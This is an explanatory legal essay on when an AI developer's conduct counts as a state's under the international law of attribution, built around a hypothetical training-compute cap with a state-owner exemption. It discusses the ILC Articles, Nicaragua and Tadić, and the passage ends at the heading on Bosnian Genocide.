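# When an AI developer's conduct counts as the state's: the international law of attribution and state-owner exemptions in an AI treaty

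## What does it mean to attribute a company's conduct to a state, and why would an AI treaty need it?

In international law, attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as an act of a state. States act only through people, so every claim that a state has broken an obligation depends on attribution. It is easy to establish for a minister or a soldier on duty. International law normally treats a private company's conduct as the company's own, but there are exceptions. These matter for artificial intelligence because many frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are companies, and some have close ties to a government.

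Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, but exempts models that belong to a state. A company in one member state trains a model well above the cap. That state's government owns a fifth of the company's shares, buys much of what it makes and has a seat on its board. A second member state protests that the company is private and that the first government should have stopped the training. The first government replies that the model belongs to the state, so the cap never applied. The two governments disagree about whether the company counts as the state under the treaty, even if they agree on every technical fact.

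International law already has rules on when a company's conduct counts as a state's. Lawyers developed them to decide when a state is responsible for a wrong, rather than who is exempt from a treaty duty, but they are still the obvious place for both governments to look.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that works on codifying international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches an obligation binding on it at the time. The International Court of Justice followed the same order when the United States sued Iran over the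 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, asking first how far the acts were legally Iran's and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

The two elements are independent. A tax inspector's visit is an act of the state and normally lawful, and a private firm may do great damage abroad without any state having acted. As the Commission puts it, attributing conduct to a state "says nothing, as such, about the legality or otherwise of that conduct".

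A state can generally breach an international obligation without causing damage or acting with bad intent, though some obligations require one or the other. The International Law Commission gave the example of a treaty under which states promise to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, even if no other state can show a loss. A cap on training would probably work in the same way. If the state itself ran the training, the breach would occur when the run crossed the limit, whether or not the model hurt anyone.

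Lawyers call the rules that impose duties *primary* rules. *Secondary* rules determine whether a state has broken a duty, whose conduct counts as the state's (attribution), and what the state owes after a breach. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the Commission's project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the Commission confined itself to secondary rules. A cap on training is a primary rule, and so is an exemption from the cap, because it determines how far the duty reaches.

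Because of this division, the ILC Articles do not by themselves settle the dispute over the exempt company. The Commission wrote its attribution rules for the purpose of responsibility and "not for other purposes for which it may be necessary to define the State", and an exemption clause is one of those other purposes. The rules would not apply to the clause automatically, but negotiators could borrow them, and a tribunal might find them a useful guide to an undefined phrase such as "a state's own system".

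### The standing of the ILC Articles

The Articles are not a treaty. When the Commission finished them in 2001, it recommended that the UN General Assembly take note of them and consider later whether to call a conference to turn them into a convention, but the Assembly has never called one. Their authority comes from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding, and from courts that treat the Articles as a statement of those rules. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, wrote in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that the Articles reflect custom "in many respects".

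That phrase leaves room for argument, and states do argue over it. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), delivered to the Assembly's legal committee in October, said that certain articles, which it did not name, go beyond existing custom. Yet it also opposed a convention, partly because negotiations could unsettle well-accepted rules, and said that states rely on many of the articles as an authoritative guide to attribution. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) similarly said that the text mixes existing law with proposals for developing it, and that states still disagree about how much of it is existing law. Other governments wanted a convention for legal certainty and equality among states. The committee adopted a draft resolution without a vote, and the subject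 returns to the Assembly in 2028, according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*.

The disagreement is less damaging to the attribution of a developer's conduct than it may sound. The International Court of Justice has expressly recognised as customary law the central rule that the conduct of a state's organs is the state's conduct. In their statements, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom singled out an attribution rule as doubtful. A government could still contest the details of the attribution rules, but rejecting them as a whole would be unusual.

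### Why private conduct is normally not the state's

International law does not make a state responsible for the conduct of all its nationals, all its residents and every company incorporated under its law, though the International Law Commission acknowledged that in theory it could. The Commission gave two reasons. Responsibility should cover only conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and people who act on their own account, without public authority, should count as autonomous.

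The Commission illustrates this with the Tellini case of 1923. Assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The killings led to a dispute between Italy and Greece, and the Council of the League of Nations put legal questions to a panel of jurists. The panel answered that a state is responsible for a political crime against foreigners on its territory only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to pursue and try the criminal, so the murders themselves did not count as Greece's acts.

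By the same reasoning, an AI company's training runs are not acts of a state merely because the company is registered or headquartered there or staffed by the state's citizens. Nor is it enough that the government helped make a training run possible, for instance by approving a power station, because attribution depends on legal criteria and not simply on causation.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to prevent or regulate private conduct. Private individuals who storm an embassy do not act for the host state, but the host state breaches its own duty if it fails to protect the building. The United Nations court applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases in 2025. If a state fails to regulate private emitters with due diligence, the wrongful conduct is the state's own omission, so there is no need to attribute the companies' conduct to it. In the imagined dispute, the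 first government could therefore lose the argument about ownership and still have to explain why it let the company exceed the cap.

### The routes to attribution

Three exceptions to the rule on private conduct matter most for companies.

- Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, meaning any part of the state's own machinery, is the state's conduct.
- Under Article 5, the conduct of a body outside that machinery is the state's if the law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity at the time.
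- Under Article 8, the conduct of a person or group is the state's if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct.

The remaining provisions cover rarer situations, such as organs on loan from another state and successful insurrections. One of them, Article 11, could matter to AI developers because it attributes private conduct to a state to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own.

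The International Law Commission described these rules as "cumulative" and also "limitative". They are cumulative because a claimant who fails on one may still succeed on another. For example, a company with no official status or public powers might still have carried out a particular project on a ministry's instructions. The rules are limitative because conduct that fits none of them is not the state's, however close the relationship seems, unless the state has given a specific undertaking that provides otherwise.

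Article 55 allows such undertakings. The general rules do not apply where, and to the extent that, a special rule of international law (*lex specialis*) governs the same matter. States may therefore write their own test of whose conduct counts as the state's. The Commission cited the UN Convention against Torture, which covers torture by a public official or with an official's consent or acquiescence, among other forms of official involvement. It thought that definition was probably narrower than the general attribution rules. Some other treaties have "federal" clauses that exclude certain component units of a state, or limit the federal government's obligations with respect to those units.

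A special rule displaces the general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. Dealing with the same subject is not enough. The International Court of Justice applied this test to the Paris Agreement in 2025, after some states argued that the climate treaties contain their own system of responsibility. The court examined the agreement's provisions on loss and damage and its compliance committee, which is non-punitive and cannot settle disputes or order remedies. It found no intention to set the general law aside.

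On this reasoning, an AI treaty with an inspectorate and a committee to encourage compliance would probably leave the ordinary rules of responsibility in place. Negotiators who wanted a different test would have to make that clear. If the treaty didn't define the scope of an exemption, the effect would be less predictable, because no general rule of responsibility determines which AI systems "belong" to a state. A tribunal would have to work that out from the treaty's wording and purpose.

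### Exemption by owner and exemption by use

A *state-owner exemption* is a treaty clause that would free an AI system or developer from duties because a state owns it, whatever the system is used for. No AI treaty in force appears to contain one in this form.

An exemption by use depends instead on what the system is for. For example, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI and human rights has exceptions for national defence and national security, as Rohit Gupta notes in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024). A state-owner exemption would cover a public weather service that trains a large forecasting model, but a defence exemption would not. Only the defence exemption would cover a private contractor that trains a target-recognition model for an army.

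If a treaty exempts AI systems by use, the parties will argue about what a system does, and a government may have to reveal the function of a secret system to claim the exemption. A state-owner exemption avoids that disclosure, which might be its main attraction to governments, but the parties would instead argue about shares, statutes, contracts and control. A state accused of a wrong usually wants to show that a company acted alone, but under a state-owner exemption, a state that wants to free its leading developer from a training cap would want to show that the company acted for the state.

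### Two other questions that go by the same name

In the law of state responsibility, attribution means attaching an action or omission to a state. Computer security specialists use the word for finding out who carried out a cyber operation, and climate scientists use it for weighing the causes of a change or an event. The International Court of Justice had to distinguish the legal meaning from the scientific one in its climate proceedings.

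Cyber cases also involve both identifying who acted and deciding whether the act counts as the state's. If investigators trace the theft of a model to three employees of a particular firm, that doesn't settle whether the theft was an act of state. But the legal question can't be answered without first identifying the actors. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the Iranian revolution, held that a claimant must identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". In the training dispute, the actor is known, and only its association with the state is in question.

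The other question is whether an AI system's own behaviour can be an act of the state. According to the Commission, there is no act of the state unless one or more people did something or failed to do it. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from this rule and asks whose conduct counts when a military system acts with little supervision. She finds that the relevant conduct is increasingly that of the people who decide to develop, buy and deploy the system, and less that of the operator, who may have no real chance to intervene. She also considers treating future systems as agents of the state under Article 8 if they become so autonomous that their link to any human decision is too weak. She finds this troubling because it would lend support to legal personality for machines.

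Gupta, writing on Verfassungsblog, objects that Boutin relies on causation, which is not the basis of attribution. He has a point, because the Commission refused to base attribution on a causal link alone. But he goes too far in saying that she absolves the state in the most autonomous cases. She proposes attributing conduct to the state under Article 8 in those cases, and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. Gupta also reports Jaemin Lee's bolder proposal that an AI system could itself be an "organ" or "entity" of the state. He rejects this as a reading of the present rules, which presuppose human beings, and Magdalena Pacholska, whom he also discusses, accepts that it would be new law.

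A treaty on training can mostly avoid that debate, because it would regulate decisions by people and organisations to assemble the chips, start the run and continue past the limit. Boutin sees no serious obstacle to attribution at the development stage when the developer is a state organ or a state-controlled entity. For a company, the hard part is showing that it is one or the other.

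## When is a developer part of the state, or using its authority?

Some AI developers could be part of the state itself, for example as an office of a ministry or a laboratory of the armed forces. Article 4 of the ILC Articles covers these organs, and everything they do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct. Article 5 can also cover private companies and other bodies to which the law gives public powers, but their conduct counts as the state's only when they use those powers.

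### Organs of every rank and kind

The International Law Commission intended the word "organ" to cover state bodies of any function or rank, in central or regional government. After the Second World War, claims commissions attributed to states the acts of mayors, police officers and the administrators of enemy property. One held Italy responsible for a decree of the region of Sicily, although Italian law gave the region autonomy. A federal government can't avoid responsibility for the acts of a component state by arguing that its constitution gives it no power over that state. A provincial computing centre that trains a model is therefore as much an organ as a national one.

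An organ's conduct counts as the state's even when the organ is doing business. If a ministry leases chips or sells access to a model, the lease and the sale are acts of the state. When the International Law Commission put this point to governments in the General Assembly's legal committee, all those that replied agreed that the "commercial" label was irrelevant to attribution. A ministry's breach of contract is also an act of the state, but it doesn't by itself break international law. That requires something more, such as a refusal by the state's courts to hear the other party.

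Official advice to industry is also an act of the state. If a minister urges a private developer to train a larger model, the urging is the state's conduct, but the training is the company's unless another rule attributes it to the state.

### Why a state cannot define its organs away

Article 4 adds that an organ "includes" any person or entity that has that status under the state's own law. A body that domestic law classifies as an organ is therefore an organ under Article 4, but a body may still be one if domestic law doesn't address its status or denies it that status.

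The International Law Commission chose "includes" for this reason. Some legal systems never list their organs, and some settle the status of public bodies partly by practice. In others, "government" means only the head of state and the cabinet. In still others, the police have a special status independent of the executive but are still part of the state. A state therefore can't avoid responsibility for a body that "does in truth act as one of its organs" merely by denying it that status.

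Separate incorporation also doesn't let a state avoid international responsibility. Ministries, commissions and state corporations often have their own legal personality, accounts and debts under domestic law, but international law disregards what the Commission called "a mere process of internal subdivision".

A state-owned company must still form part of the state's organisation, and act in that capacity, to count as an organ. If it has no official status, the International Court of Justice requires complete dependence on the state, which is very hard to prove.

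### A model trained in a military laboratory

Suppose that a defence ministry's laboratory trains a general-purpose model above the cap in the imagined treaty. A colonel runs the laboratory, civil servants staff it, and it rents spare computing time to drug companies. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, classes military cyber commands and signals-intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency as state organs. Like them, a military AI laboratory would be an organ because it is part of the armed forces. The training run and the rental business are therefore both the state's conduct.

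Suppose the ministry turns the laboratory into a limited company, but the staff, the building and the colonel stay, and the ministry still approves every project. Incorporation alone would not stop the laboratory from being an organ of the state. The state would have a much better case that it was no longer an organ if, in practice, the new company chose its own projects, raised its own money and hired whom it liked.

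A mixed team is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues imagine a state that forms a team from a private cybersecurity company and several government institutions to manage an emergency, and keeps full authority over everything the team does. They think the team could be an organ of the state even if national law never recognised it. A joint training project could also qualify, but only if the state really kept full authority. Even then, only the team would be an organ, and the company's work for its other customers would remain its own.

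The state can be responsible before anyone uses the laboratory's model. Boutin argues, for example, that this can happen when the state fails to ensure during development that a military system complies with international law.

### Public powers in other hands

Article 5 attributes conduct to a state when four things are true:

- The person or body is not an organ under Article 4.
- The law of the state empowers it.
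- The power is an element of governmental authority.
- The body is acting in that capacity in the particular instance.

The International Law Commission intended the article to cover "parastatal" entities, which exercise some governmental authority in place of the state's organs, and privatised state corporations that keep a few regulatory functions. It can also cover public corporations, semi-public bodies and, "in special cases", private companies.

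State ownership does not decide whether Article 5 covers a developer's conduct. Under paragraph 3 of the commentary, a body's classification as public or private and its freedom from executive control are not decisive either. A government could own every share in a developer without bringing any of the developer's conduct under Article 5, and a developer with no public shareholder could still fall under it. In the dispute imagined earlier, the government's 20% stake and board seat would not help it on this question.

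Article 5 covers a body even if it has independent discretion over how it uses its power, without state control. Maddocks (2019), in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*, a study of private military companies and cyber contractors, points out that this can make attribution easier to prove under Article 5 than under Article 8, which requires evidence of instructions, direction or control.

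The deciding factor is the public power an entity exercises. For example, private security firms may work under contract as prison guards and, in that role, detain and discipline prisoners. An airline may have delegated powers over immigration or quarantine. In a case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, an autonomous Iranian foundation held property for charity and had powers that included identifying property for seizure. The International Law Commission thought that Article 5 would have covered the foundation's administration of the property it had allegedly expropriated.

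The Commission's clearest example is a railway company with police powers. The company's conduct is the state's when its officers use those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys rolling stock. The example goes back to a reply the German government gave before a codification conference in 1930. Germany argued that it does not matter internationally whether a state polices an area with its own force or entrusts the job to an autonomous body, and mentioned private railways that states permitted to maintain a police force.

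An AI company could be in the same position as the railway. Suppose a statute appointed a developer to inspect its competitors, with power to enter their data centres and order them to halt a training run. Such an order would be an act of the state, but selling chatbot subscriptions or training the developer's own next model would not. Article 5 attributes particular acts, so it cannot establish that a company as a whole is the state.

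Under paragraph 7 of the commentary, the law must also specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. It is not enough that a law lets all citizens use force in self-defence, or that it permits an activity "as part of the general regulation of the affairs of the community". The Commission concluded that Article 5 covers "a narrow category".

### Whether a contract is enough

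The law must empower the company, and a statute that names the company and lists its powers clearly does so. Governments often use contracts instead, and a contract is not itself a law.

A contract may be enough to confer governmental authority, since the International Law Commission described the prison guards as working under one. Maddocks agrees, provided that a more general legal authority allows the government agency to delegate the power by contract. She relies on James Crawford, the Commission's special rapporteur during the last stage of drafting. In his view, where a public contract lawfully confers governmental functions, the law that authorises the contract is the empowering law. Some states require specific legislation for such contracts, while the British government can make contracts under its executive powers without a statute.

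A company can therefore fall under Article 5 without a statute of its own. It is less clear how much detail the contract needs. The commentary requires specific authorisation, but Crawford did not think the empowering law had to define the body's role exhaustively. In Maddocks's example, a contract for armed guards should specify whom or what they protect, what equipment they may use and whether they may use force, but it need not set out their daily patrols.

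By analogy, a contract that lets an AI company decide visa applications would have to specify which applications the company may decide and whether it may refuse them, but not every software setting. A contract confers no public power, however detailed, if under it a ministry only buys access to a model or pays for a training run of a certain size.

Attribution is more complicated if the visa company subcontracts the decisions to a second firm. If the original contract allowed that, Maddocks would treat the second firm's acts as potentially attributable to the state. If it did not, the state never directly empowered the second firm and so has a stronger case against attribution, particularly if it stops the arrangement as soon as it finds out.

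It is also doubtful whether a court order gives a company state authority. Microsoft carried out six operations against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) before it joined the US government in further ones, and companies that do this apply to a court for authorisation. Maddocks thinks a court order fits the ordinary meaning of Article 5, because courts are organs of the state. But she also notes that US law enforcement agencies need the same approval for their own operations. That suggests the order permits an operation without giving the company a public power, so it is a weak basis for attribution.

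### Whether training a model is a governmental function

The International Law Commission deliberately left "governmental authority" undefined. It thought that, beyond a certain point, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It listed four factors of particular importance: the content of the powers, how the state confers them, their purpose, and how far the body is accountable to government for using them.

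This flexibility can lead to inconsistent results. Ago worried that it would be absurd for one state to be responsible because its own organs performed a public function, while another avoided responsibility because it used outside institutions for the same function. Views of which functions are governmental also change over time. In 1971 Ago gave public transport and the post as examples of public tasks, but Maddocks thinks they would be unlikely to count as governmental today.

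The content of the power is the most useful factor in deciding whether AI training exercises state authority. Prison discipline, immigration control, quarantine and the identification of property for seizure all involve authority over other people or their possessions. A developer that assembles chips and data and runs a training algorithm exercises no such authority.

Maddocks also uses a "private person" test, under which a function is probably governmental if a private body could not lawfully perform it for a private client. Companies routinely train models for private clients. She treats supplying military equipment, installing a computer network for the armed forces and selling software to a state as commercial, like the railway's tickets. Training a model for a ministry looks much the same.

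A licensing system might seem to change this. Suppose a member state carries out the treaty by banning all training above the cap except under a government licence. One of Maddocks's own examples suggests that a licensed training run would be an exercise of governmental authority. In 2011 several governments allowed merchant ships to carry weapons against Somali pirates, and she concludes that armed guards on those ships exercise governmental authority because private people could not do the job without permission.

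Applied to training, that reasoning would also treat many ordinary licensed trades as using state authority. The International Law Commission expressly excluded activity that the law merely permits as part of general regulation, and a training licence would normally be only a permission of that kind. The guards also had a power to use force, which a licensed developer lacks.

The argument is stronger for military training runs. Maddocks would also consider where the work takes place, how closely it relates to military activity, who benefits, and what tools or information the state supplies. She draws on English cases about state immunity, the law on when one country's courts may hear a claim against another state. The courts treated medical and educational services for personnel at US air bases in Britain as sovereign activity. By the same reasoning, training a targeting model on classified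 data at a military site might also be sovereign activity.

The analogy is open to doubt. The United Kingdom told the Commission that the principles of state immunity do not necessarily determine whether a state is responsible for a body's acts. Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail, whom Maddocks cites, conclude that logistics and catering are not governmental even when an army in the field depends on them. A targeting model is closer to combat than catering is, so a tribunal could decide either way. But a finding that the training was governmental would have to rest almost entirely on its context, because the training itself involves no public power.

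Some uses of a model are much easier to classify. Maddocks counts interrogating detainees, gathering or analysing intelligence for military operations, operating military equipment and carrying out destructive cyber operations as governmental functions. If a state lawfully empowered a company to do any of these, and the company used its own model to do so, Article 5 would probably cover the operation. It would not cover the earlier training of the model, just as a railway's purchase of carriages remains commercial even if its police officers later patrol in them.

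A company might also use delegated surveillance powers to collect the data it trains a model on. The collection would then be the state's conduct. Attribution of the later training would depend on whether the company was still carrying out the intelligence task or was making a product to sell.

### The case for a wider reading

*Attribution in International Law* (2024) calls the attribution rules underinclusive and increasingly outdated. States have handed functions in immigration, prisons and education to private actors, which has reduced their control and their potential responsibility. Meanwhile, power has become more concentrated in state-owned enterprises, some of which invest around the world.

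Maddocks proposes changing the rule so that a body's conduct is attributed to the state whenever the state positively empowered it to exercise public functions, even if it did so unlawfully or informally. Her main example is the Shabbiha, armed civilians who helped the Syrian government crush protests in 2011 and whom a United Nations inquiry estimated at 10,000. The government gave them weapons, money and security clearances, but apparently no legal authority. Under the text of Article 5, the government could therefore use them as police and avoid attribution because it had ignored its own law. Maddocks finds this perverse, since a state may not ordinarily rely on its domestic law to escape responsibility.

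Some of the history supports her. Ago's 1971 draft did not require empowerment by law, and the Commission added the requirement three years later without clearly explaining why. Japan later proposed deleting it and argued that domestic law should only create a presumption. The International Court of Justice left the requirement out when it mentioned Article 5 in its *Armed Activities* and *Bosnian Genocide* judgments, and so did the International Committee of the Red Cross in its study of customary humanitarian law. Maddocks concludes that the requirement may not be part of customary law.

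Maddocks admits that the text is against her. Crawford considered removing its reference to domestic law in 1998 and decided to keep it. The bodies the rule covers are by definition outside the formal structure of the state, so a delegation under the state's law is the obvious basis for their authority. He also thought that Article 8 sufficiently covered bodies that act for a state in fact. Maddocks answers that Article 8 often fails in practice because evidence of instructions or control is lacking. That is a good reason to amend the rule, but it doesn't show that states have already accepted a different one.

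Her judicial evidence is also thin. In both judgments the International Court of Justice found that Article 5 did not apply, so it did not need to list every element. She also relies on the 1925 *Zafiro* case, in which a tribunal held the United States responsible for the actions of the crew of a merchant ship supplying its navy. The tribunal emphasised the nature of the ship's service, as she says, but the International Law Commission cited the same case in support of Article 8.

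Article 5 is less settled as customary law than Article 4. Chen and colleagues describe Articles 4 to 11 as widely recognised custom, but Maddocks found in 2019 that no international court or tribunal had commented specifically on the status of Article 5. This leaves room for her argument, though a tribunal that followed the published text would still require empowerment by law.

Maddocks's wider reading would matter mostly for AI developers that do security work under an informal arrangement. If an intelligence agency quietly gave a developer hacking tools and asked it to attack a foreign network, the tools and the request could count as empowerment under her reading. It would not cover a government that merely knew of such attacks and did nothing. It also would not make ordinary model training governmental, because it relaxes only the requirement of a lawful delegation, and the company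 must still be performing a public function.

### Organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority

If the ministry orders its military laboratory to stay below the cap and the colonel lets the run continue anyway, the run is still the state's conduct under Article 7. What an organ, or a body with governmental authority, does in its official capacity counts as the state's conduct even if it exceeds its powers or disobeys instructions. The state can't avoid attribution by having another ministry disown the colonel.

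Spain argued in 1898 that without the rule, other states would usually have no way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. This argument is especially strong for a secret laboratory, because foreign governments are unlikely to see the instructions it receives.

The rule does not cover private conduct, which can be hard to distinguish from official conduct. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission attributed the killing to Mexico because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means which that status gave them. Chen and colleagues apply the same rule to a military officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid without authorisation. But they treat an official as a private actor if the official uses cyber infrastructure to commit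 crimes exclusively for private gain.

A person's conduct is attributed to the state if they appear to act officially, even if they want money, as the officers in *Caire* did. If the colonel prolongs the training run in the hope of a promotion, he is using his office, and the state is responsible. An engineer who secretly copies the finished model to sell it is probably acting privately, but a tribunal might hesitate because she too used means that came with her position, in her case access to the model.

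Article 7 applies in the same way to companies under Article 5. Maddocks attributes to the United States the abuse of detainees by contracted interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The government had not authorised the abuse, and the contract may have forbidden it, but the interrogators committed it in the course of their official role. She takes the same view of the guards from the security company Blackwater who killed seventeen Iraqis while escorting a US State Department convoy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, gives the example of a company that a state empowers to defend government networks by passive means only. If the company hacks back at an attacker, the state is responsible.

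The developer with inspection powers could also exceed its authority. If its inspectors copied a competitor's model during an official visit, the state could not defend itself by arguing that the statute allowed them only to look. If the developer broke the cap with its own commercial model, Article 7 would make no difference, because the developer was not acting as an inspector when it trained that model.

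Article 7 doesn't cover a company whose only link to the state is that it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If such a company goes further than the state asked, Article 8 determines whether the excess is the state's conduct.

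## How much state control is enough?

A developer with no official status or public powers may still act for a state if the state in fact runs its work. Article 8 of the ILC Articles covers this situation but doesn't specify how much control the state must have, and two international courts have given different answers. Their cases concerned rebels and armies, so applying them to a company that trains AI models isn't straightforward.

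### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 lists instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one, but it must relate to the conduct that allegedly broke international law. If a ministry directs a company's work on weather forecasting, that doesn't make the company's work on its chatbot attributable to the state. The International Law Commission added that conduct is attributable through direction or control only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it.

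Article 8 does not require the conduct to involve public power, so it is more promising than Article 5 for attributing AI training to a state. If a state instructs a company to train a model, the training can be the state's act even though the company could lawfully do the same for a private customer.

Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* traces the terms "instructions", "direction" and "control" through the drafting. In 1974 Roberto Ago proposed to cover anyone who was in fact acting "on behalf of" the state, and he expected proof that state organs had given the person a task. In 1998 James Crawford proposed a wider text, which covered instructions or "direction and control". He thought that an express instruction would be very difficult to prove in many operations, particularly those that would obviously be unlawful if they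 were the state's. The drafting committee then changed "direction and control" to "direction or control", so that a claimant would need to prove only one.

Mačák concludes that each term has its own meaning. But many lawyers, including Crawford in his later writing, treat direction and control as a single standard, as does most of the Commission's commentary.

Instructions are the simplest to understand. A state tells a private body to do something. The state need not specify every detail, and if its instructions are deliberately vague, it bears the risk of how the body interprets them. But a general appeal is not an instruction. Before the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini called on young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States. The International Court of Justice held that this did not specifically authorise seizing the embassy. Similarly, a president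 who urges the country's AI companies to win a technological race hasn't instructed any of them to train a particular model.

Direction is harder to define, because few courts have discussed it. Mačák describes it as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate body but may not order each act. For evidence of direction, he borrows a test from the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which said in a dispute over Korean memory chips that a government's direction of a private body would usually involve some threat or inducement.

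Mačák's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Suspicion fell mainly on the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged writing it. Separate teams reportedly wrote parts of the worm, probably without knowing what the whole was for, and some may have been criminal organisations working under contract. Mačák thinks that if a state managed such teams over a long period and used payment to induce them to work, that would amount to direction.

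A ministry that steers a developer's research for several years in return for continued funding might be directing the developer in the same way. Payment alone would not be enough, since ordinary customers also pay. Mačák requires the private body to be subordinate to the state.

A company may also go further than the state asked. Suppose a ministry tells a developer to train a model just below the treaty's cap, and the developer continues past the limit because it wants a better product to sell. The Commission would ask whether the extra training was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private body does not bear the risk that the body will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state controlled the operation itself, the conduct is attributable to the state even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

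### *Nicaragua*: paying for a rebel army

In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), usually called *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice ruled on US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The United States funded their military activities from 1981 until September 1984, and then funded what Congress called humanitarian assistance. The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main rebel force, the FDN.

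Besides money and weapons, the United States gave the rebels information about Nicaraguan troop movements through the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, stated that the CIA had chosen or approved the force's political leaders and general staff. He also said that it influenced tactics, for example by telling the rebels in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops and in 1984 to destroy them.

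Nicaragua argued that the contras had no real autonomy, so their killings, kidnappings and torture were acts of the United States. The court first considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so much under its control, that the law should treat them as a US organ. If they had met this test of *complete dependence*, the United States would have been responsible for their conduct in general.

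The court found no clear evidence that the United States had actually exercised enough control over the contras "in all fields". It thought that the contras had been completely dependent on the United States in the early years, but they apparently kept fighting after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984. Dependence also gave the United States only the potential for control, and the court wanted evidence of how far it had used that potential. A congressional committee had reported that the United States could control the contras only by stopping the aid. The court took this as a sign of how much power the United States could have had over them.

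A developer that earns nearly all its income from one ministry is in a similar position. The ministry could close the company by ending the contract, but a claimant would have to show that the ministry had used the threat of doing so to decide what the company did.

Nicaragua also argued that the United States had decided the timing of the contra offensives, because new American funds had arrived before each one. The court accepted that an offensive might have had to wait for the money, but found that this did not prove the United States had planned it. By the same reasoning, a government grant followed by a large training run does not prove that the government planned the run.

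The court then held, in paragraph 115, that to attribute particular abuses to the United States, Nicaragua would have to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the alleged violations occurred. American participation was insufficient in itself, even if it was "preponderant or decisive" in financing, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation. Even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough, because its members could have committed the abuses without American control.

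The United States was therefore not responsible for the contras' acts, but it was still responsible for its own conduct in supporting them. For example, the court examined a CIA manual on psychological warfare that advised the rebels to "neutralize" judges and officials. Supplying the manual was an act of the United States, whether or not anyone followed the advice.

The court did attribute some attacks to the United States. Latin American agents whom the CIA called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets" had carried out specific tasks, including attacks on ports and oil installations. US personnel had paid, instructed and supervised them, or had helped plan and execute the operations. Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail, whom Mačák cites, read this as a finding of effective control. If they are right, *Nicaragua* includes an example of control that meets the test as well as one that fails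 it.

### *Tadić*: controlling an army across the border

The second case was the trial of an individual rather than a state. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was tried for crimes against non-Serb civilians in Bosnia. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, the case concerned events in 1992, when civilians were held in several prison facilities after the takeover of the Prijedor area and the attack on the town of Kozarac.

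The ICTY (1999), the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had to decide on appeal whether the rules on grave breaches, which are certain serious violations of the Geneva Conventions, applied to the defendant. These rules applied only if the armed conflict was international. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, and after that the war looked like an internal one between the Bosnian government and the Bosnian Serb army. It would still be international if the Bosnian Serb army was acting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

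The judges found no test in the law of war for deciding when an irregular force acts for a foreign state. They turned to the general law of state responsibility and found *Nicaragua* unpersuasive. They reasoned that attribution exists to stop states from using private people for tasks that officials should not perform and then disowning those people. They thought the necessary degree of control could vary with the facts and saw no reason to require a high degree in every case.

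They kept a strict test for individuals and unorganised groups. If a state hires someone to blow up a foreign power station, a claimant must prove that the state gave specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards, not just that it had general authority over the person.

The judges adopted the looser test of *overall control* for organised groups with a hierarchy. A military unit has a chain of command and rules, and its members normally do what its leaders want, so it is enough for the state to control the group as a whole. In the passage that the International Law Commission quotes, overall control had to go beyond "the mere financing and equipping of such forces" and include participation in planning and supervising their military operations. Once a state has this control, the group's acts are attributable to it even if it gave no instructions for them or told the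 group not to carry them out.

The tribunal found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. The conflict was therefore international, and the appeal judges convicted Tadić of grave breaches as well as other crimes.

The judges were also more willing than the Commission to hold a state responsible when its agent misuses a lawful task. They gave the example of a private detective whom a state asks to protect a foreign diplomat, but who seriously mistreats him instead. They would hold the state responsible, by analogy with an official who exceeds his authority. On that view, a state might be responsible if its ministry asks a developer to train a model below the cap and the developer exceeds it, though it probably would not be under the Commission's general rule.

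### *Bosnian Genocide*: the International Court's reply

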